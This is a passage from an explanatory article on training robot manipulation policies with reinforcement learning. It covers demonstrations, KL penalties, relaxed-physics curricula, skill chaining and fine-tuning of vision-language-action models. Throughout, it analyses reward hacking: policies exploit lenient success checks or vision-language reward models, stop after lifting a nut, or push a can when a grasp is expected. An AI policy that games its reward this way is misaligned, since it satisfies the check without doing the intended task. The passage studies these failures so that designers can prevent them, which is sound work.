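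With a potential-based reward, moving back a stage subtracts the reward that moving forward added, apart from a small difference due to discounting. An arm that accidentally drops the peg loses the reward for grasping it and regains that reward by picking the peg up again. The arm is therefore rewarded for recovering but gains nothing by dropping the peg on purpose.

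## Using demonstrations, easier practice and pretrained policies

Tracking stages still requires a person or model to write a reward for each stage. Another approach leaves the reward unchanged, often given only once for success, and changes the robot's initial abilities or early training. Researchers give the robot recordings of successful attempts, make the physics easier at first, teach skills separately, or start from a policy that can already do part of the task. These methods help the robot find the reward, but they affect exploits less directly because they don't correct a faulty reward or a lenient success check.

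### Successful attempts in every batch

Rajeswaran and colleagues trained their hand with 25 demonstrations, using a method that pushed it towards the demonstrated actions. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) showed that a robot can benefit from recordings without being pushed to imitate them. Their method, RLPD, stores the recordings separately from the robot's own attempts and draws half of every training batch from each store.

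From the first update, the recorded successes let the value function learn which states lead to a reward, before the robot itself has succeeded.

Mixing the data was not enough. The value network has to estimate returns for actions that neither store contains, and some of its estimates are far too high. The policy then becomes more likely to choose those actions, and later estimates build on the inflated ones. Ball and colleagues added layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network so that its estimates can't exceed a limit set by the weights of the last layer. They also trained several value networks together and made more updates per step.

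Ball and colleagues tested RLPD on three sparse-reward tasks for a simulated hand: turning a pen, opening a door and moving a ball. The recordings contained 500 attempts, including 22 expert human demonstrations. On a measure that rewards fast completion, RLPD scored 2.5 times the best earlier result on the door task. It still beat earlier work when they kept only the 22 human demonstrations. Without layer normalisation, however, RLPD made no progress on any of the three tasks with those 22 demonstrations. Both versions had the same successes to learn from, so the failure came from bad value estimates, not a lack of reward.

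RLPD does not constrain the policy to stay close to the recordings. Ball and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the recordings may be poor and the robot should be free to improve on them. But without that constraint, RLPD offers no protection if the robot finds an exploit.

### Choosing between an imitator and a learner

Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh (2023), in *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, keep two policies. They train the first to imitate the demonstrations and then freeze it. The second starts from random and learns by reinforcement. At each step both propose an action, and the robot takes the one with the higher estimated value:

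$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in \{a_{\text{imitate}},\, a_{\text{learn}}\}} Q(s,a).$$

In IBRL, an imitator and a learner each propose an action, and the robot takes the one with the higher estimated value. If the imitator's action has an estimated value of 0.6 and the learner's 0.4, the robot takes the imitator's action. Once the learner finds an action with an estimated value of 0.7 in that state, the robot takes that one instead. IBRL applies the same rule when it updates the value function, so the estimate for one step assumes that the robot will take the higher-valued proposal at the next.

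Hu and colleagues used sparse rewards throughout. Their hardest simulated test was robomimic's NutAssembly-Square task with camera images and 50 human demonstrations. IBRL solved it within 500,000 steps, while RLPD stayed below 60% success. So did a method that trains a single policy by imitation and then improves it by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for departing from the demonstrations.

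Performance fell further when Hu and colleagues removed the imitator from the value updates than when they removed it from the choice of actions. Demonstrations therefore help with credit assignment as well as exploration. An imitator that can finish the task gives the value function a reasonable estimate of an early action's value, even while the learner fails.

They also trained real arms, for between half an hour and two hours per task. These are success rates over 20 trials:

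| Method | Lift a block | Open a drawer | Hang a cloth on a hook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 50% | 55% | 65% |
| RLPD | 95% | 85% | 15% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement with a penalty | 90% | 50% | 35% |
| IBRL | 100% | 95% | 85% |

On the cloth task, two of the three methods ended up worse than the imitation policy trained on the same 30 demonstrations. Small differences in where the arm grips or drops a cloth can change the outcome completely, which makes returns hard to predict.

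IBRL can get stuck too. If the value function underrates a good action from the start, the robot keeps choosing the imitator's action instead and never corrects the estimate. Hu and colleagues describe a softer version that usually takes the higher-valued action but sometimes tries the other. It worked better than the original when the policy received exact states, but made little difference with images.

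### When staying close to the demonstrations prevents exploits

A demonstrator rarely moves the table or holds a hand in front of the camera. A policy that stays close to the demonstrations will therefore rarely do these things, and reinforcement learning cannot strengthen behaviour that never occurs.

Some algorithms enforce this closeness with a penalty. Let $\mu$ be the policy that imitates the demonstrations, and let training maximise the expected return minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $\mu$, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. If we treat each episode as a single choice, the best policy gives an episode $\tau$ with return $R(\tau)$ the probability

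$$\pi(\tau) \propto \mu(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)/\beta}.$$

The ratio of exploits to genuine successes is then the imitator's own ratio multiplied by $e^{(R_{\text{exploit}} - R_{\text{success}})/\beta}$.

Suppose the imitator produces one exploit for every 200 genuine successes. If a loose success check gives a reward of 1 for either, the exponent is zero and the ratio stays at 1 to 200 however long training lasts. Without the penalty, the policy may drift towards whichever is easier to repeat, since both earn the same reward. Now suppose the reward comes from a vision-language model that accepts the exploit every time but accepts only half the genuine successes. The exploit then earns 0.5 more on average. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio rises to about 3 exploits for every 4 successes. With $\beta = 0.05$, it rises to 110 exploits for every success. A penalty therefore works well against exploits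 that earn the same reward as success, but much less well against those that earn more.

The penalty also can't help much when the exploit is part of the demonstration. In the nut task where Gumbsch and colleagues found reward hacking, the reward model often classified an attempt as successful when the arm had only lifted the nut. Every successful demonstration includes that lift, so an arm can imitate the expert closely up to that point and then stop. Gumbsch and colleagues used IBRL and RLPD, neither of which penalises departures from the demonstrations. IBRL's imitator only proposes an alternative action, so the robot stops if a false reward gives stopping a higher estimated value than the imitator's next movement.

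Demonstrations also don't make a success check stricter. Hu and colleagues wrote rule-based success detectors for their real arms, and Gumbsch and colleagues cite that work's tracking of coloured pixels as an example of a fragile rule. Such a detector can be adequate for episodes that resemble the demonstrations and still accept something else that puts the right colour in the right place.

### Relaxing the physics, then restoring it

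An arm can also practise an easier version of the task first. The Lego study did this by starting some episodes with the brick already in the gripper. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* generalises the version that relied on a trained controller by having an existing policy supply a sequence of starting states for the policy being trained. *RMTL* (2026) applies the idea to rewards from a vision-language model, beginning with easy starting conditions and working towards random ones. It reports that training could not start without this, because the model's scores hardly changed when the gripper was far from anything mentioned in the task description.

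In *Learning Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation Skills via Privileged Action*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed the simulated physics instead. In one of their tasks, a Franka arm has to lift a box measuring 15 by 10 by 6 cm that lies flat on a table. The gripper opens only 8 cm, so it can't grip the box from above. The arm has to push the box until part of it hangs over the table's edge, then grip it across its 6 cm height.

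The reward is the simulator's default for lifting an object. It rewards bringing the gripper close to the object, lifting the object, and bringing it close to the goal, with a success bonus and a penalty for jerky motion. No term rewards pushing. Under this reward, the standard algorithm PPO learned to hold the gripper at the centre of the box and never lifted the box. Holding the gripper there earns the full reward for closeness, and pushing the box towards the edge earns nothing until the policy learns the side grip.

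Mao and colleagues train the policy in three phases:

1. The arm can pass through the table. A virtual table 30 cm lower stops it, and each time success exceeds 70%, the virtual table rises by 10 cm until it meets the real one.
2. Collisions are normal, but the policy can also apply a force directly to the object. The force works only while the object is close enough to the gripper and moving at nearly the same velocity. Each time success exceeds 70%, both limits tighten by a tenth.
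3. The policy trains with ordinary physics.

The reward stays the same throughout, so the safeguards against dependence on false physics are all in the schedule. One is the virtual table, without which the arm could reach under the box and lift it with its forearm, a habit that would be useless later. The invisible force also acts only horizontally. It can slide the box to the edge but can't lift it, so the policy still has to learn a real grip to earn most of the reward.

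Mao and colleagues note, however, that the policy often kept trying to move the arm through the table after collisions were turned back on. The second phase gives it another way to make progress while it unlearns this habit. The velocity limit then encourages the policy to move the hand with the object, which is much of what a real push requires.

In the published settings, the schedule shrinks the distance limit from 8.5 to 0.6 and the velocity limit from 4.25 to 0.3 in 26 steps, but it never weakens the force itself. If the distances are in metres, the policy can still move an object 60 cm from the gripper at the end of the second phase. The force then disappears all at once. A policy that still needed it would do badly in the third phase, so the final results are a fair test of whether the policy depends on the force, even though the schedule doesn't prevent that dependence.

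In simulation, the average return on the box task was about 23,400, against 65 for PPO. When Mao and colleagues put low walls around the table to block the push, the same reward led the arm to tilt the box against the robot's own base to grip it. When a multi-fingered hand had to pick up scissors, training without the second phase failed, and training without the first was slower and ended at a lower return. Mao and colleagues report returns, not success rates, so the gap of several hundred times on the box task doesn't show how reliable the policy is.

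They also ran the box tasks on a real arm to show that the behaviour did not depend on errors in the simulator. The gripper hid too much of the box for the cameras to estimate its pose, so the arm replayed motions recorded in simulation. A successful replay shows that a movement is physically possible, but it gives little evidence about whether the policy could correct itself if the box slipped.

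This method mainly addresses exploration. The reward still has the local optimum where PPO got stuck, but by the time the simulation returns to ordinary physics, the policy has already found behaviour that gets much more reward. If the reward favoured the wrong final result, easier practice would also help the arm find that result sooner.

### Training skills separately

Skill chaining trains a separate policy for each skill and runs the policies in order. Each policy has a short task with its own reward, so exploration is far easier. The weakness is the handover, because one skill can meet its own success criterion but end in a state from which the next cannot begin.

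In the example of the box on the table, a pushing skill trained only to bring the box to the edge may not leave the right amount overhanging. If the overhang is too small, the gripper can't close on the box, and if it is too large, the box falls. Suppose pushing succeeds 95% of the time, 60% of those successes leave the box graspable, and grasping then works 95% of the time. The chain succeeds in about 54% of attempts, compared with the 90% you would expect from multiplying the two skills' success rates.

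One remedy is to train the grasping skill from the states in which pushing actually ends. In a long chain, though, each skill adds variation, so later skills must handle a growing range of starting states. T-STAR, a 2021 method tested on simulated furniture assembly, also adjusts the earlier skill. A classifier learns to tell apart the states where the next skill can succeed and the states where the current skill tends to end. The current skill then earns extra reward for ending in a state where the next skill can succeed.

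That extra reward is also a learned proxy, so a skill could in principle reach end states that the classifier wrongly rates as suitable. T-STAR makes such errors less likely to last by continuing to train the classifier on the policy's latest end states, much as *DrS* does with its stage classifiers. Mao and colleagues cite another variant, in which a learned estimate of whether each transition is feasible guides further training of the separate skills. They prefer a single policy because dividing the task by hand may rule out solutions such as tilting the box against the robot's base.

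Plan-Seq-Learn (2024) uses a language model to break the instruction into steps, a motion planner to bring the gripper near the object for each step, and reinforcement learning only for the part that involves contact. This makes exploration much easier because the policy never has to discover how to move the gripper across the table. The planner also makes handovers more regular by starting each contact phase from a similar position. However, it can't correct a crooked grip, so it carries the object to the next step at the same bad angle.

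Dividing control can also add failures. In some hierarchical methods, one network sets subgoals and another earns reward for reaching them. If the second network is penalized for the cube's distance from its subgoal only while gripping the cube, it can avoid the penalty by never gripping it. On a short task such as PickCube, which an ordinary policy learns quickly, a hierarchy has little benefit to justify this risk.

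### Improving a pretrained policy with success alone

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly started from vision-language-action (VLA) models, which have already learned to imitate many demonstrations. *SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026; first released in September 2025) used only a sparse reward, given for success and not for progress.

Their algorithm is a version of GRPO, which needs no value function. The policy makes several attempts from the same starting scene, and the algorithm compares their rewards. Attempt $i$ with reward $R_i$ has the advantage

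$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes every action in the successful attempts more likely and every action in the failed ones less likely. This credit assignment is crude, because a clumsy movement in a successful episode gets the same credit as the decisive one. Over many episodes, the effects of irrelevant movements should average out.

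These are the success rates on long tasks before and after reinforcement learning, starting from the same model, OpenVLA-OFT, after training on demonstrations:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long, 1 demonstration per task | 17.3% | 91.7% |
| LIBERO-Long, 50 demonstrations per task | 86.5% | 98.5% |
| RoboTwin: hand a block from one arm to the other | 33.1% | 57.8% |
| RoboTwin: stack two bowls | 40.6% | 75.8% |
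| RoboTwin: arrange blocks by colour | 70.2% | 81.3% |
| RoboTwin: put bottles in a bin | 42.2% | 60.9% |

On LIBERO-Long, reinforcement learning with one demonstration per task outperformed imitation alone with 50 demonstrations. The amount of practice probably matters a great deal. A similar starting policy barely improved when Jiang and colleagues allowed only 2,500 simulated episodes for the same suite.

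Later work reports large gains on real robots. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) started with imitation policies that succeeded 36%, 44% and 12% of the time on three two-armed tasks, and raised those rates to 92%, 88% and 38%. Its only label is whether each episode succeeded, but people stepped in during some episodes. The method has to separate those interventions from the robot's own actions so that the policy isn't credited for what a person did. In *RL Token* (2026), a person labels each episode when it ends, which takes someone's time but avoids a hand-written success check.

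*Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (2026) argues that on long tasks, a success reward alone gives even a pretrained policy too little help in correcting mistakes along the way. The method uses a vision-language model's progress estimates to initialise the value function, and also rewards the policy for being certain of its actions. A policy could exploit the certainty reward by becoming confident in wrong actions, and the method keeps the success reward partly to guard against this.

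Training can also fail without any exploit. *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (2026) reports that when the vision-language part of the model was frozen and only the part that outputs actions was trained, success often rose, levelled off and then fell towards zero. The reward was success itself, so the policy lost reward as it got worse, which makes this a failure of optimisation.

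### When the starting policy never succeeds

GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, because every advantage is zero. Li and colleagues discard such groups, along with those in which every attempt succeeds, and sample again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ contains both outcomes is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

In a group of eight attempts, the chance of at least one success is 78% at the starting success rate of 17.3% on LIBERO-Long, but only 9% for a policy that succeeds 1.2% of the time. Sampling more attempts does not help if the success rate $p$ is zero.

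Li and colleagues tested this on five RoboTwin tasks, giving the model different numbers of demonstrations before reinforcement learning:

| Demonstrations per task | Five-task average, before | After | Picking up two bottles, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 7.3% | 25.4% | 1.2% | 4.3% |
| 1,000 | 28.2% | 50.4% | 29.7% | 68.3% |

The model in the top row was pretrained on a huge number of robot recordings but never succeeded on these tasks. A pretrained policy therefore makes exploration easier only if it already succeeds at the task occasionally.

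Li and colleagues also propose that reinforcement learning brings negligible gains when the starting success rate is below about 5%. The evidence for any specific threshold is thin, since only the two-bottle task started between zero and 5%. Its success rate also more than tripled, though from a very low base, and might have kept rising with longer training, because the share of useful groups grows as the policy improves.

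For tasks below any such threshold, a pretrained model can still guide a separate learner. *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026) has the model suggest actions only occasionally and trains the learner to move in roughly the suggested direction. A model that is too slow or imprecise to insert a peg can still guide the arm towards the hole.

### From grasping to pushing

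In one RoboTwin task, the robot has to move a can next to a pot. Every demonstration shows an arm grasping the can, carrying it and setting it down. After reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues' policy pushed the can into place instead. It also learned to push in tasks that require placing one object to the left or right of another. Li and colleagues call this a "pushcut", describe it as a more efficient solution that the policy discovered, and explain that it could emerge because grasping and pushing earn the same reward.

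It also tests the success check. The check evidently accepts a can that never left the table. Nobody could have learned this from the demonstrations, because all of them would have passed a stricter check too. Pushing is fine if the can only has to stand beside the pot, but not if the robot is meant to learn to place things or if the next task has a raised edge in the way. A designer who wanted a grasp could have required the can to rise a few centimetres on the way.

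Li and colleagues don't report how often the policy pushed. They tested trained policies on real arms, where training only in simulation raised average success from 17.5% to 38.5%, so the improvement can't come entirely from simulator exploits. But their table of real-robot results includes none of the tasks in which they describe pushing, so they don't show whether the pushes would work on a real robot.

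Several of Li and colleagues' training choices made a new strategy more likely. They sampled actions more randomly than usual, let unlikely actions gain probability faster, and removed the penalty for departing from the starting policy. By the earlier calculation, such a penalty would have kept pushes about as rare, relative to grasps, as they were before training. When they compared training with and without the penalty, removing it slightly improved success and cut training time by about 10%. But they ran that comparison on LIBERO-Long, so it doesn't show whether the penalty would have prevented the pushing. The more random sampling alone raised success on the same suite by about 15 percentage points, so giving it up to avoid shortcuts would also reduce useful exploration.

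Newer rewards may encourage such shortcuts further, because many of them also pay for speed. *PolicyTrim* (2026) points out that a yes-or-no reward gives slow and fast successes the same score, and stops teaching anything once nearly every attempt succeeds. It adds a reward for saving steps. Another recent method, π*0.6 (2025), derives this reward from one success label per episode:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step, if the episode succeeded} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step, if it failed} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

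If the constant $C_{\text{fail}}$ is larger than the maximum number of steps, the robot can't gain by failing early, and the fastest success earns the most. Suppose pushing the can takes 100 steps and lifting it takes 200. Under a plain success reward both earn the same, but under this reward pushing earns about 100 more. A reward for speed therefore favors any quick method that the success check accepts, including dropping a bowl from above instead of setting it down.
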